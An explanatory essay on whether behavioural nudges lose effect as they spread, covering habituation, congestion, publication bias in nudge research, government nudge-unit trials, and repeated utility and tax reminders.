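# Do Nudges Still Work When Everyone Uses Them?

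## What it means for a nudge to scale

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, meant to influence what people do. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. *Nudging Consent and the New Opt Out System* (2024) quotes their definition, which covers any aspect of the choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Choice architecture is the way options are presented, including their order, their wording, the effort each one takes and what happens if the person does nothing. Anyone who arranges these things, such as a benefits manager or a website designer, is a choice architect.

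*Nudging* (Sunstein, 2014) lists ten nudges and suggests that default rules may be the most effective. A default is the outcome a person gets by making no choice, as when an employer enrols new staff in the pension plan but lets them leave it. A reminder can be a text message about tomorrow's doctor's appointment. A social comparison tells people how they compare with others. For example, a utility may show a household its electricity use beside that of its neighbours.

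Most research on nudges evaluates one nudge in isolation, on the outcome it targets, as Trachtman (2019) points out in *Intervention Externalities due to Limited Attention*. Outside the trials, a person may receive nudges from a bank, a pharmacy, a charity and several apps in one morning. *Consumers Are Becoming Wise to Your Nudge*, a market researcher's article in Behavioral Scientist, asks whether a world saturated with nudges still resembles the one in which researchers first studied them.

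### Three meanings of "scale"

People use the word "scale" for three different changes, and only one of them bears on that question.

When an organisation gives the same nudge to more people, the effect often shrinks for reasons unrelated to anyone else's nudges. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, analysed 123 randomised trials covering over 20 million people and found smaller effects where few people were already inclined to act and where researchers measured the outcome broadly. In one vaccination trial they re-analysed, text reminders raised COVID-19 vaccinations at UCLA Health, the Californian provider that sent them, by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. Counting vaccinations anywhere in California cut the effect to 1.0 point, and extending the period to eight weeks cut it to 0.05 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Many of the people who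 responded would have had the vaccine anyway, somewhere else or a little later. Government nudge units also recorded smaller effects than academic journals had led them to expect, partly because of publication bias, as journals publish large or statistically significant results more often than small or null ones.

An organisation may instead repeat a nudge to the same people, so the number of exposures grows while the population stays the same. One hospital system repeatedly alerted its doctors to patients who might suit a clinical trial, and the doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

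Nudging may also scale through saturation, when many organisations nudge the same person at once. The legal scholar Arden Rowell came closest to describing this early on, arguing in *Once and Future Nudges* (2017) that nudges first had to prove themselves against bans and taxes, and now had to coexist with other nudges that draw on the same limited attention. Rowell's example is the window sticker on new cars in the United States. One federal rule requires a crash-safety label of at least 15.75 square inches, and another requires a fuel-economy label of at least 31.5 square inches, designed on behavioural principles to stand out. Space that goes to one label cannot go to the other, so the safety regulator has a reason to respond with a bigger or brighter label whether or not it benefits the buyer. Rowell did not measure what buyers looked at, and recognised that one label could also help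 the other. A striking fuel label might draw attention to the whole sticker, or save buyers enough effort to leave some for the crash ratings.

People can easily mistake the first two changes for saturation because all three tend to happen together. A nudge that works in a pilot goes to more people, then goes to them again, while competitors copy it. Someone who plots its effect over ten years sees it fall but can't tell from the plot alone which change caused the decline.

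Layering several nudges on one screen also resembles saturation, although a single designer controls all of them. In *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games*, Manhardt and Duane (2026) had 181 young adults play an unpaid game in which they opened up to ten boxes in turn, each showing a dollar amount, and tried to stop at the highest. Players who saw both a counter of opened boxes and a cue about other people's choices stopped at an average of $181.83, compared with $192.21 for players who saw only the counter. This evidence is weak because each of the eight groups had only about 23 players, and the interaction was significant only at the 10% level in the main regression. Combining nudges also did not reliably change when players stopped, which was the behaviour the nudges acted on.

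### Six ways an effect can shrink

Habituation is a weaker response to a particular message because the person has already encountered it. In data, the response starts high, declines with each exposure, and recovers when the sender changes the message or pauses. Fatigue is a reduced willingness to pay attention or make decisions because of the number of requests a person receives, whatever their content. A fatigued person responds as weakly to a new message as to an old one, and responds less on days when more requests arrive.

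Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to tell these two apart using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians' software issued more than a million reminders about vaccines, screening and the like. To test for habituation, the researchers checked whether acceptance of six newly introduced reminders declined after an early peak, and found no such decline. But with each additional reminder per patient visit, a clinician became 30% less likely to accept any given one. The study was observational, and clinicians who receive more reminders tend to see sicker patients, though the estimate adjusts for that. Clinicians who received more drug-safety alerts per visit also accepted more of the other reminders, which is hard to explain by fatigue.

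Congestion would produce much the same pattern as fatigue. Under congestion, people are as willing to act as before, but each message gets less response because others compete for the same limited attention. The median clinician in that study received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians attended to a fixed number and ignored the rest, going from 3.2 to 4.2 would by itself cut the acceptance rate by about 24%, which is within the study's margin of error, a drop of 18% to 40%. The two can be told apart by the total number of messages a person acts on, which stays level under congestion as more arrive but falls under fatigue.

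Reactance is the urge to resist, or do the opposite, when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. Habituation and congestion can reduce a nudge's effect to zero but cannot reverse it, so the telltale sign of reactance is a nudged group that ends up below the control group. In *Nudges that fail*, Sunstein (2017) listed reactance among the reasons nudges disappoint and added that it "appears to be rare".

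Persuasion knowledge is what people have learned about the tactics others use to influence them and the motives behind those tactics. Because people distrust the tactic itself, rewording the message does not help, and even a first-time sender faces distrust caused by others. In data, response to the tactic falls for every sender, especially among people who have often met it elsewhere. An article in Behavioral Scientist reports a 2019 British survey in which most respondents took hotel sites' "only two rooms left" messages for sales pressure. It compares the danger to antibiotic resistance, because commercial overuse might spoil a technique for a health service that needs it.

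A countermeasure is a deliberate step, taken by the person nudged or by a third party, that offsets a nudge. In a study described by The Living Library, Damgaard and Gravert found that e-mail reminders to past donors of a Danish charity increased gifts in the short term but also increased requests to leave the mailing list. Firms usually counter a nudge with friction, the time and effort needed to pick an option. In Credit Slips' *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the legal scholar Lauren Willis argued that a company can design the opt-out from a protective default so that the customers who most need the protection give it up. Spiegler (2015), in *On the Equilibrium Effects of Nudging*, showed in formal models that the market's reaction can reverse a nudge's effect. Unlike the other mechanisms, countermeasures leave evidence such as unsubscribe requests or a redesigned form. They should be strongest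 where somebody loses money if the nudge works.

### What a trial holds fixed

An ordinary randomised trial gives a nudge to some people, chosen by chance, and measures its effect by comparing them with those who didn't receive it. This works because the two groups are otherwise the same, including in their exposure to other organisations' nudges. The trial therefore measures the nudge's effect only at the level of saturation at the time, and cannot show how that effect changes as nudges become more common.

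An invented example makes the consequence plain. A person opens five messages a day, picked at random from those that arrive, and acts on 4% of the messages opened. No one acts without a message. If *n* senders each send one message a day, and *n* is at least five, the chance that any one message produces an action is

4% × 5/*n*.

A person who gets messages from five senders opens them all, and each message yields 4%. With twenty senders, each message has a one in four chance of being opened, so its yield falls to 1%.

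Now suppose the twentieth sender runs a trial before joining in. The treated group acts on the new message 1% of the time and the control group never does, so the sender correctly reports a gain of one percentage point. An earlier sender who ran the same trial when there were only five senders correctly reported a gain of four points. Neither trial measures the effect on the other senders. When the twentieth message arrives, the response rate for each of the other nineteen falls from about 1.05% to 1%, and these losses add up to one percentage point, which cancels the newcomer's gain. The person still opens five messages and acts, on average, once every five days. Every sender after the fifth only moves actions from one cause to another, although each has an accurate trial to justify the cost of sending.

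The example borrows its structure from an economic model in *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008). In the model, a household opens junk mail at random, so a message's chance of being read is the number opened divided by the number sent. Senders keep joining until that chance, multiplied by the profit from being read, just covers the cost of sending. None of them counts the harm to the others, so the household's attention becomes a common property resource, like a fishery open to every boat. When there is congestion, a small tax on sending leaves senders and receivers better off as a group. If the extra senders have less to offer, the household expects less from an average envelope and opens fewer. The invented example leaves out this response, so it may understate the loss. Anderson and de Palma cite an estimate that 46% of American bulk mail was sent to landfill or recycled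 unopened.

A trial can detect saturation only if it varies the other nudges as well. The simplest design has four groups, which receive one nudge, the other, both or neither. Metcalfe and colleagues ran such a trial with two kinds of energy report and found that neither weakened the other, as Metcalfe recounts in *Do nudges crowd each other out?* Trachtman used a similar design with 3,845 people who had agreed to track their meditation and their meals on a phone. Messages about meditation raised meditation by 8.8 percentage points and lowered meal tracking by 2.4. Messages about meals raised meal tracking by 16.6 points and lowered meditation by 2.8, from a base of only 9.4%.

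Unlike in the invented example, the two sets of messages in Trachtman's study did not detectably weaken each other's effects. Meal messages lowered meditation by a similar amount whether or not people also received meditation messages, so a trial of the meditation messages alone would have reported about the same effect with or without the competition. A stable effect across trials therefore does not rule out that one nudge reduces the behavior another promotes. Both experiments also involved only two nudges and one coordinator, a much simpler setting than one with twenty senders who have never communicated.

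### The argument from advertising

Because direct evidence on saturation is scarce, people reach for the closest thing with a long history. The argument runs:

1. Nudges work as advertisements do.
2. Advertisements lost force as they multiplied.
3. So nudges will lose force as they multiply.

This is a current worry in retail. In *The end of the nudge*, written for a retail association, Ranka (2026) questions whether shoppers still give star ratings and one-click advertisements the attention they need to work.

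The first premise fits some nudges much better than others. A reminder or a social comparison has to be noticed and believed, as an advertisement does, but a default works on people who pay no attention. A new default also usually replaces another one, since something must happen to people who do nothing, whereas a new reminder adds to the existing ones. Experiments by Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch are consistent with this distinction. Nudging people to attend to one demanding task could make them choose worse in another, according to the University of Copenhagen (2021). But *The Double Dividend of Nudges* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024) reports that simplifying one decision or giving it a good default also improved participants' performance on the other task.

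The second premise is a claim about history, and theory can only make it plausible. Anderson and de Palma (2013), in *Shouting to Be Heard in Advertising*, showed how more messages overall can lead advertisers to send still more to get noticed, until the extra messages eliminate the profit. Anderson and Peitz (2023), in *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity*, add that smaller media platforms carry more advertising because they bear less of the congestion it causes. Finding out whether real advertisements weakened requires measurement, usually of advertising elasticity, the percentage change in a brand's sales when its advertising rises by one percent. The premise implies that elasticities fell as advertising grew.

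"Lost force" can also mean either that each message has less effect or that all the messages together do. In the invented example, each message lost three quarters of its yield when the number of senders rose from five to twenty, but the total response did not change. A charity deciding whether to send one more reminder needs to know the yield of that reminder. A government that wants to know whether nudging as a whole still changes what people do needs the total, and evidence that single advertisements became weaker would not show that.

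## Government nudge units: why effects shrank outside the journals

Governments took up nudging quickly. By 2017 the OECD had counted more than 200 "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research to public services, often by rewriting letters, e-mails and forms. Two of the largest in the United States were the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team (a company that began inside the British government), which worked mostly with American cities. Both kept a record of every trial they ran, whatever the result, and shared those records with Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, two researchers at Berkeley.

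In *RCTs to Scale* (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial), DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared these records with the published research. From the units' 165 trials, they kept the 126 that randomly assigned people, had a clear control group, offered no money and measured a yes-or-no outcome. In one, members of the armed forces received a simpler e-mail about re-enrolling in a savings plan, and in another, a city sent postcards urging residents to bring their homes up to code. For comparison, they applied the same filters to the trials covered by two earlier reviews of published nudges, which left 26 papers.

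| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| People | 505,337 | 23,556,095 |
| Share of control group who acted | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect, percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Median effect, percentage points | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Median number of people per treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect a typical trial would detect 80% of the time, percentage points | 6.3 | 0.8 |

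The average government nudge had about a sixth of the effect of the average published one. In both groups, the median effect is lower than the average because a few very successful nudges raise the average. Half of the government nudges raised take-up by 0.5 percentage points or less.

DellaVigna and Linos excluded defaults from this comparison because the units had tried only two. The 1.4-point effect therefore comes from messages and forms, and it is little evidence about automatic pension enrolment, whose long-run effects are a separate question.

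One paper also inflated the journal average. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) looked up the largest effects in the data for *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. The top three came from a single paper on a Swedish supermarket, where a person dressed as an employee spoke to shoppers about organic bananas. The organic share of banana sales rose by 43 to 51 points, but this was measured against the previous week's sales rather than a randomly assigned control group. Dropping the paper lowers the journal average from 8.7 to 6.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos rechecked the 37 largest effects and accepted the lower figure, which still leaves a gap of five points between the journals and the nudge units to explain.

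### How selection inflates an average

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a nudge with no effect would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A small trial can meet this standard only with a large estimate. Journals that prefer significant results will therefore publish overestimates, even if every researcher is honest.

Suppose that a reminder raises the share of people who act from 10% to 12%, a true effect of two points. A thousand teams each test it on 500 people, with another 500 as a control group. In trials of this size the estimates scatter around the truth with a standard error, or typical miss, of about two points, and an estimate has to reach about 3.9 points to be significant. Some 169 of the thousand trials get that far, and their estimates average 5.0 points. The other 831 average 1.4. If journals publish all the significant trials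 and one in ten of the rest, a reader finds 252 papers, with an average effect of

(169 × 5.0 + 83 × 1.4) / 252 ≈ 3.8 points.

That is nearly double the true effect. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.44 points. More than 99% of the trials reach significance, so journals publish nearly all of them, and the published average is 2.0 points. Journals prefer significant results equally in both cases, but this preference inflates the published average only when trials are small.

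The journal papers show signs of this kind of selection. DellaVigna and Linos looked at the strongest result in each paper and found nine that cleared the significance threshold by less than one standard error, but only two that missed it by the same margin. Among the journal trials, the less precise ones also had larger reported effects, which was not the case among the nudge units' trials.

To measure how much selective publication inflated the journal results, they fitted a model with three assumptions. The true effect varies from trial to trial. The published estimate equals the true effect plus random error, which is larger in smaller trials. A paper with no significant result is less likely to be published than a paper with at least one. They then found the spread of true effects and the publication chance that best reproduce the 26 papers. In the best fit, a paper without a significant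 result is a tenth as likely to be published as other papers, and the average true effect of the journal nudges is 3.9 points.

On the original figures, selective publication accounts for 4.8 of the 7.3 points between the two samples, or 66%. A version of the model that also accounts for the type of nudge puts the share at 77% and attributes about another 20% to the type. The usual summary, "about 70%", lies between these two estimates, which have large standard errors of 26 and 19 percentage points respectively. DellaVigna and Linos (2020) had concluded in the working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale* that publication bias could explain the whole difference.

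They also used the model to estimate how large the government nudges' effects would have appeared in journals. With small samples and selective publication, the units' average of 1.4 points would have appeared as 3.35. With the same selection but the units' own large samples, it would have appeared as 2.43. Small samples without selection would have left it at 1.4. Journal readers seem to have based their expectations on inflated figures. In a survey taken before the results were out, the median academic predicted an average of 4.0 points for the nudge units, while the median nudge practitioner predicted 1.95.

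Most of the remaining difference comes from the kinds of nudges the two groups tested. More than a quarter of the journal nudges involved contact in person, compared with fewer than 1% of the government nudges. The in-person journal nudges averaged 14.8 points. Journal researchers also worked more often on environmental choices, where their average was 23 points, although that figure includes the bananas. Some of these differences come from scale, since a city that writes to 10,000 households cannot easily send someone to each door. Involving academics made no visible difference, as government trials with a university researcher on the team averaged 1.0 point.

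The calculation assumes that the units' records are free of selection because no trial could go missing from them. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, questioned this, since an analyst with a complete list of trials can still choose, after seeing the data, which outcome to emphasise or which adjustments to make. When they refitted the units' results, models in which unfavourable results tended to go unreported did better than models without selection, by 96% to 4% in the version closest to DellaVigna and Linos's and by 75% to 25% in a more flexible one. They also compared 32 of the federal office's published analysis plans with its final reports and found that 28 of the plans did not specify a sample size, which leaves room to stop collecting data when the results look favourable. Maier and colleagues call the evidence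 suggestive and found no proof that anyone had done this. If they are right, even the estimate of 1.4 points is somewhat too high.

### The dispute over what remains

A larger and angrier argument about the same bias began in January 2022 over *The effectiveness of nudging*, in which Mertens, Herberz, Hahnel and Brosch pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of *d* = 0.43. The unit *d* is the difference between the nudged group and the control group divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. It lets researchers combine outcomes as different as calories and donations. Mertens and her colleagues found publication bias but judged it moderate. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) point out in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* that the average fell to 0.31 under moderate bias and to 0.08 under severe bias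 in the Mertens team's own checks. Mertens and her colleagues still based their conclusions on the uncorrected figure.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of the bias and gives most weight to those that predict the data best. The average dropped to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, it was 0.11. The results differed by type of nudge:

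| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as social comparisons | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread because their results differed by type of nudge. They found evidence against an average effect for information and assistance nudges, but could not tell either way for structure nudges. For all nudges together, models with and without an average effect fitted the data about equally well in the main analysis, while the analysis of the most precise estimates favoured an effect by about three to one. Effects also varied within almost every category, so some nudges might work even where the average was zero.

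Szaszi and colleagues put more weight on that variation. They got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 from three other corrections. But they noted that even with an average of 0.08, 95% of the studies' effects would fall between −0.92 and 1.08, and that researchers had barely begun to identify why some nudges work and others fail.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reopened the argument by challenging the corrections' assumption that true effects follow a bell curve, with as many above the average as below it. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, a bell curve centred near zero can fit the data only if researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. The data are equally consistent with most nudges doing very little, a few doing a lot, and hardly any backfiring, in which case the true average is above zero.

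Replication Index also averages the positive effects alone, and gets 0.26 from Maier and colleagues' model and 0.44 from one of the models Szaszi and colleagues used. This is much less convincing, because the effects above zero would have a positive average even if nudges had no effect on average. In a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, about the spread in the second of those models, the positive values average 0.40. An agency also can't pick out in advance only the nudges that will turn out well.

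The nudge-unit records are useful because they include the trials that failed. DellaVigna and Linos also found that a single bell curve fitted the government trials badly and two overlapping groups fitted them better. One group contained 78% of the trials and had an average effect of 0.35 points, while the other had an average of 5.1 points. This resembles the lopsided pattern that Replication Index proposes, but the effects are closer in size to the corrected estimates than to the original one. A rise of 1.4 points from 17.3% is about 0.04 standard deviations, or about 0.15 under a different conversion that gives more weight to trials where few people acted to begin with. The average message from a nudge unit therefore seems to have some effect, but far less than 0.43 would suggest.

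### Who received the nudge, and what counted as a response

Saccardo and colleagues compared 123 trials, 65 run by academics and 58 by a government agency. The academics' effects were 5.7 points larger on average. Saccardo and colleagues looked at whether differences in the people nudged or in how researchers counted their responses could explain the gap.

One cause was baseline motivation, meaning people's inclination to act before anyone nudges them. The share of the control group that acted gives a rough measure of it. Effects grew as this share rose to about 30%, then shrank as it rose further. A reminder helps someone who means to get a vaccine but keeps forgetting. It does little for someone who distrusts vaccines and nothing for someone who has already booked. The academic trials had recruited people who were more inclined to act, and their control-group share was 14 percentage points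 higher than in the government trials.

The other cause was substitution, in which a nudge changes where or when people act but not whether they do. Some UCLA Health patients, for example, would have had the vaccine anyway. Trials that could miss action taken elsewhere reported effects 4.1 points larger, and trials that stopped counting within a week reported effects 6.9 points larger. Academics were about 29 percentage points more likely than nudge units to use each of these narrow measures.

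When Saccardo and colleagues accounted for motivation and measurement, the gap between academic and government trials fell from 5.7 to 3.0 points. Both factors still mattered in a model that corrected for publication bias. But the trials also differed in many other ways, and the explanations overlap. A small academic trial with a narrow outcome may show a large effect for two or three of these reasons at once, so adding this reduction to DellaVigna and Linos's 70% does not give the total share explained.

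Saccardo and colleagues' own field experiments avoid part of this difficulty because they allow comparisons within one message and one health system. The two trials covered 187,134 and 149,720 unvaccinated patients of UCLA Health in early 2021. The first reminder's effect shrank as the researchers widened the count from UCLA Health to all of California and from four weeks to eight. The eight-week statewide effect is 0.05 points in the paper's introduction but 0.5 in the detailed results. The larger figure fits the statement in those results that the effect had halved since the fourth week.

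The effects of reminders varied with patients' motivation. Reminders worked better on patients who had recently had a flu vaccine than on those who hadn't, and patients in counties that voted Republican in 2020 responded little or not at all. The second trial tested another reminder on patients who had still not booked or received a vaccine eight days after the first one. This reminder raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the first. The most willing patients had left the group by then, so the second message went to more reluctant people. The response to successive messages can fall in this way even without habituation, when no individual has become less responsive.

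The same reasoning may explain an apparent failure to replicate. Rabb and colleagues sent similar texts in Rhode Island and found no effect on vaccinations. They texted people who were still unvaccinated a month or two after every adult became eligible, and counted vaccinations anywhere in the state. Only 2% of their control group got a first dose during the study, compared with 31% in the UCLA trial.

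Substitution does not always happen. Saccardo and colleagues looked for it in a later trial of booster reminders among 314,824 patients and found none. Those messages directed people to CVS, a pharmacy chain that already gave most of the boosters, so few people could be diverted from elsewhere.

A nudge that people must first choose to receive can also fail because few people choose it. In *When Nudges Fail to Scale* (2020), Löschel, Rodemeier and Werthschulte worked with a large public utility on a phone app for saving energy. The app prompted a random selection of its users to set a target for their electricity use. Despite mass advertising and generous financial incentives, few people in the general population wanted the app. Among those who installed it, the prompt had no detectable effect on consumption.

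### What the gap can show about wear-out

The 8.7-point and 1.4-point effects come from different trials on different people, and many of the trials ran in the same years. The difference between them is therefore not a decline over time, although people often cite it as proof that nudges wear out. None of these studies measured how many other nudges participants were receiving, so we can't use them to compare people who received many with people who received few. Even the control groups may have been getting other messages about the same programme. DellaVigna and Linos state that their analysis of scaling did not cover the wider effects that arise when an intervention comes into general use.

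Their data give mixed evidence on whether nudges wear out over time. Government trials from 2015 and 2016 had an average effect of 1.88 points, and later ones 0.97. Wear-out could explain this fall, but the later trials may have tackled harder problems, and a rough calculation from the overall standard error suggests that a difference of this size could be chance. In the journals, the average effect rose from 7.1 points in papers published up to 2014 to 10.2 in later ones. DellaVigna and Linos also found that when a government partner had run at least two experiments, the later experiments worked as well as the earlier ones. This is only mild evidence against wear-out, because a partner's successive trials did not necessarily reach the same people.

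Publication bias makes wear-out harder to detect because it inflates the starting estimate. In the invented example, journals reported 3.8 points for a reminder whose true effect was 2.0. A government that later tested the same reminder on 10,000 people would measure about 2.0, so the effect would appear to have fallen by almost half even though people responded exactly as before. Replications also tend to find smaller effects than the published estimates in other fields, including television advertising. A study of saturation therefore needs a starting estimate that was reported regardless of its size.

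## Utility reports and reminders: repeating nudges and adding more of them

Utility companies have produced much of the best evidence on the effects of repeatedly nudging the same people, and some of the only evidence on the effects of adding a second nudge. They can write to the same households for years, choose at random who gets a letter, and measure the response from meter readings. Their trials often cover tens of thousands of homes, so selective publication, which inflates the results of small trials, has little effect on the initial estimates.

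The best-known message of this kind is the home energy report, which the American company Opower produced for utilities to send to their customers. The front page compares a household's recent energy use with that of 100 neighbours in similar houses. The back shows how the household's use has changed and offers energy-saving tips. The tips vary between reports and depend on the home, so a household that uses a lot of electricity in summer may read about efficient air conditioners. By 2014, 6.2 million American households were receiving these reports every month or every few months.

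### Home energy reports over five years

Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied Opower's three longest-running programmes, which covered 234,000 households. The programmes randomly assigned households to receive reports or not, and after about two years randomly selected some recipients to stop receiving them. This second randomisation lets researchers separate the lasting effect of past reports from the effect of further ones.

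One of the three utilities had meters that recorded electricity use every day, so Allcott and Rogers could follow the response to each report. In the week after each of the first four reports arrived, households used a little under 0.2 kilowatt-hours a day less than in the week before, about the same saving as switching off three old 60-watt bulbs for an hour. Their use then rose again. Among households that received a report every quarter, it rose fast enough to erase the saving in just over three months, but the next report arrived before that happened. From the fifth report on, the immediate drop was less than a fifth as large.

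This looks like a nudge wearing out, but the total saving was growing at the same time:

| Electricity saved, kilowatt-hours per day | Upper Midwest | Northwest | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of reports | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Second year of reports | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Later years, reports stopped | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Later years, reports continued | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

The average household used about 30 kilowatt-hours a day, so the continued reports saved roughly 3%. In households whose reports stopped, the saving shrank by 10% to 20% a year, far more slowly than it had between the early reports. Households that kept receiving reports saved 50% to 60% more in those later years than those whose reports had stopped. Only about 2% of recipients asked the utility to stop sending the reports.

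Allcott and Rogers explain the pattern with two processes. A new report reminds people to turn off the lights, but they lose interest after a week or two. In the meantime, some form a habit or buy a more efficient appliance, and these changes keep saving electricity without reminders. Big purchases explain little of the saving. In the Southwest, 48 of every 1,000 households that received reports joined the utility's rebate and loan programmes for things like insulation and refrigerators, compared with 44 of every 1,000 in the control group.

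People may therefore have responded less to later reports because they had habituated to the letters, or because they had already made the changes the letters suggested. The trial doesn't show how much each contributed. Stopping the reports gave up about a third of the later saving, even though a utility that looked only at the week after each report would have concluded that they had stopped working by the second year. The results still support sending fewer reports once people have changed their habits. Allcott and Rogers estimate that frequent reports followed by less frequent ones would be more than three times as cost-effective as a single round.

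### An appeal that faded and came back

A response that has faded through habituation should recover after a pause. Opower's trials could not test this, because households whose reports stopped never got them again. *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives* (Ito, Ida and Tanaka, 2018) reports a trial of 691 households near Kyoto that could test it.

On hot summer days and cold winter days, when electricity was scarce, one group of 154 households received a message asking them to use less electricity during three specified hours the next day. It offered no reward. A second group received a similar message together with a steep price rise for those hours, from about 25 cents a kilowatt-hour to 65, 85 or 105 cents. A control group received neither. Ito and his colleagues repeated this on 15 days in summer, paused for about three months and repeated it on 21 days in winter. They grouped the days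 into rounds of three and measured how much less electricity each group used than the control group:

| Round of three days | Appeal, summer | Appeal, winter | Higher price, summer | Higher price, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 16.8% | 16.9% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.3% | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 0.5% | −0.3% | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 11.9% | 14.8% |
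| 6 | – | 1.6% | – | 15.6% |
| 7 | – | 1.1% | – | 15.5% |

The appeal lost most of its effect after three days, regained all of it after the break, and lost it again. The individual figures are imprecise, with standard errors of two to three and a half points, but the same pattern is unlikely to have appeared in both seasons by chance. Households in the price group were still saving 12% or more at the end of each season, so the appeal group had stopped responding to the message rather than run out of electricity to save.

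The appeal and the energy report differ in ways that could explain why one faded and the other didn't. The appeal used the same words each time, sometimes on consecutive days, and responding took a fresh effort each time. Once the messages ended, the group's electricity use was indistinguishable from the control group's, so the appeal left no habit behind. The reports arrived at least a month apart with new figures and new tips. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that spacing and variety protect a repeated nudge. The Kyoto households were also unusually willing to join an energy experiment. Ito and colleagues invited all 40,710 residential customers in the area and offered about $240 for taking part, but only 1,659 agreed, and some of those turned out to be ineligible. Such willing participants may respond more strongly to a first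 appeal than their neighbours would.

### What remains after the last letter

Several studies of water use measure how long the effect of a single nudge lasts, though they are often cited as evidence that nudges wear out with repetition. *The Persistent Impacts of Norm-Based Messaging and Their Implications for Water Conservation* (Bernedo, Ferraro and Price, 2014) followed over 100,000 households after a utility nudged them once, during a drought. The message combined technical advice, an appeal to conscience and a comparison with other households. Its effect fell by almost half after a year but was still detectable years later. *The Persistence of Treatment Effects with Norm-Based Policy Instruments* (Ferraro, Miranda and Price, 2011) found that only the messages with a social comparison had a lasting effect.

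The halving is decay, the fading of an effect after the nudge has stopped. It can't be habituation, because people can't habituate to a message they receive only once. The remedy for decay is to send another message, whereas the remedy for habituation is to pause. *Nudging for impact* (Van Rookhuijzen, 2023), a Dutch thesis on healthy eating, also distinguishes a nudge's effect over many exposures from its effect after the nudge is removed.

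In another water trial, the effect disappeared much sooner after the reports stopped. For *Residential Water Conservation During Drought*, Jessoe, Lade and colleagues (2019) worked with the utility in Burbank, California, where 13,880 of 16,900 homes were to receive six reports, one every two months. Each report compared a home's water use with that of similar households. Over the year of reports, these homes used 3.8% to 4.8% less water than the others, and the number of gallons saved per hour hardly changed between the first half of the year and the second. Two months after the reports ended, the saving was intact. It shrank by a third in the third month and was gone by the fifth.

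Households in Burbank showed no sign of habituating to the reports while they kept arriving, but the savings disappeared completely soon after they stopped. Part of the reason may be that households changed their habits without replacing their appliances. They watered their lawns less and used less water indoors, but they did not apply for more of the utility's rebates on efficient appliances. Drought rules also ended at about the same time as the reports. In June 2016 the state dropped its demand for a 25% cut and the utility allowed lawn watering on more days, so households lost several reasons to save at once.

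### A yearly letter to late taxpayers

Reports that arrive every month or two give people little time to forget the last one. *Are Repeat Nudges Effective?*, written for Behavioral Scientist by the researchers who ran the study, describes a field experiment in Ontario that tested a much longer interval. They worked with the province's Ministry of Finance on organisations that had missed the deadline for a payroll tax return, about 6,300 in the first year and 6,200 in the second. Each organisation received either the standard notice or a version that rearranged the same information into a plan stating when, where and how to file.

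The planning version of the letter made organisations file 4.1 days sooner in the first year and 5.3 days sooner in the second. These two figures provide little evidence about repetition, since about three quarters of the second year's organisations were new to the trial. But some 1,500 organisations were late in both years, and because the researchers randomly assigned the letters again each year, it was a matter of chance which of these had already seen the planning version. It worked again on those that had, if anything slightly better. Organisations that received a single letter were just as likely as others to be late the following year.

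The result shows that a nudge can work more than once, but the conditions made this easier to show. The letters came a year apart, which is long enough to forget the first. Staff also leave, as the researchers point out, so the person who opened the second letter may never have seen the first. The trial also stopped after two letters, a point at which even the Kyoto appeals still had some effect.

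In a 2026 experiment, Preiner et al. asked 154 people to choose a lunch on an imitation meal-ordering site every day for three days. One group received feedback while choosing, another saw an assortment designed to encourage healthy orders, a third had both and a fourth had neither. Orders became healthier from the first day to the second in every group. By the third day they had become less healthy again in both the feedback group and the control group. Because the control group had no nudge to get used to, the decline in the feedback group may not be habituation. The improvement lasted better in the group with both nudges, whose orders scored 24% higher for healthiness than the control group's on the third day. But the groups averaged fewer than 40 people, the orders were hypothetical and the result only just reached significance (p = 0.04), so the experiment justifies a larger study but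 is weak evidence that combined nudges last.

Studies in real canteens and restaurants are larger, but they have trouble following individuals. Van Rookhuijzen describes a restaurant that moved a vegetarian dish on its menu and made it easier to see. The effect grew over three months, but diners who had never seen the menu kept arriving, so the growth doesn't show how any one person responded to seeing it again. A utility's customer list is much better for studying repetition because the same people stay on it.

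### A second report from the same company

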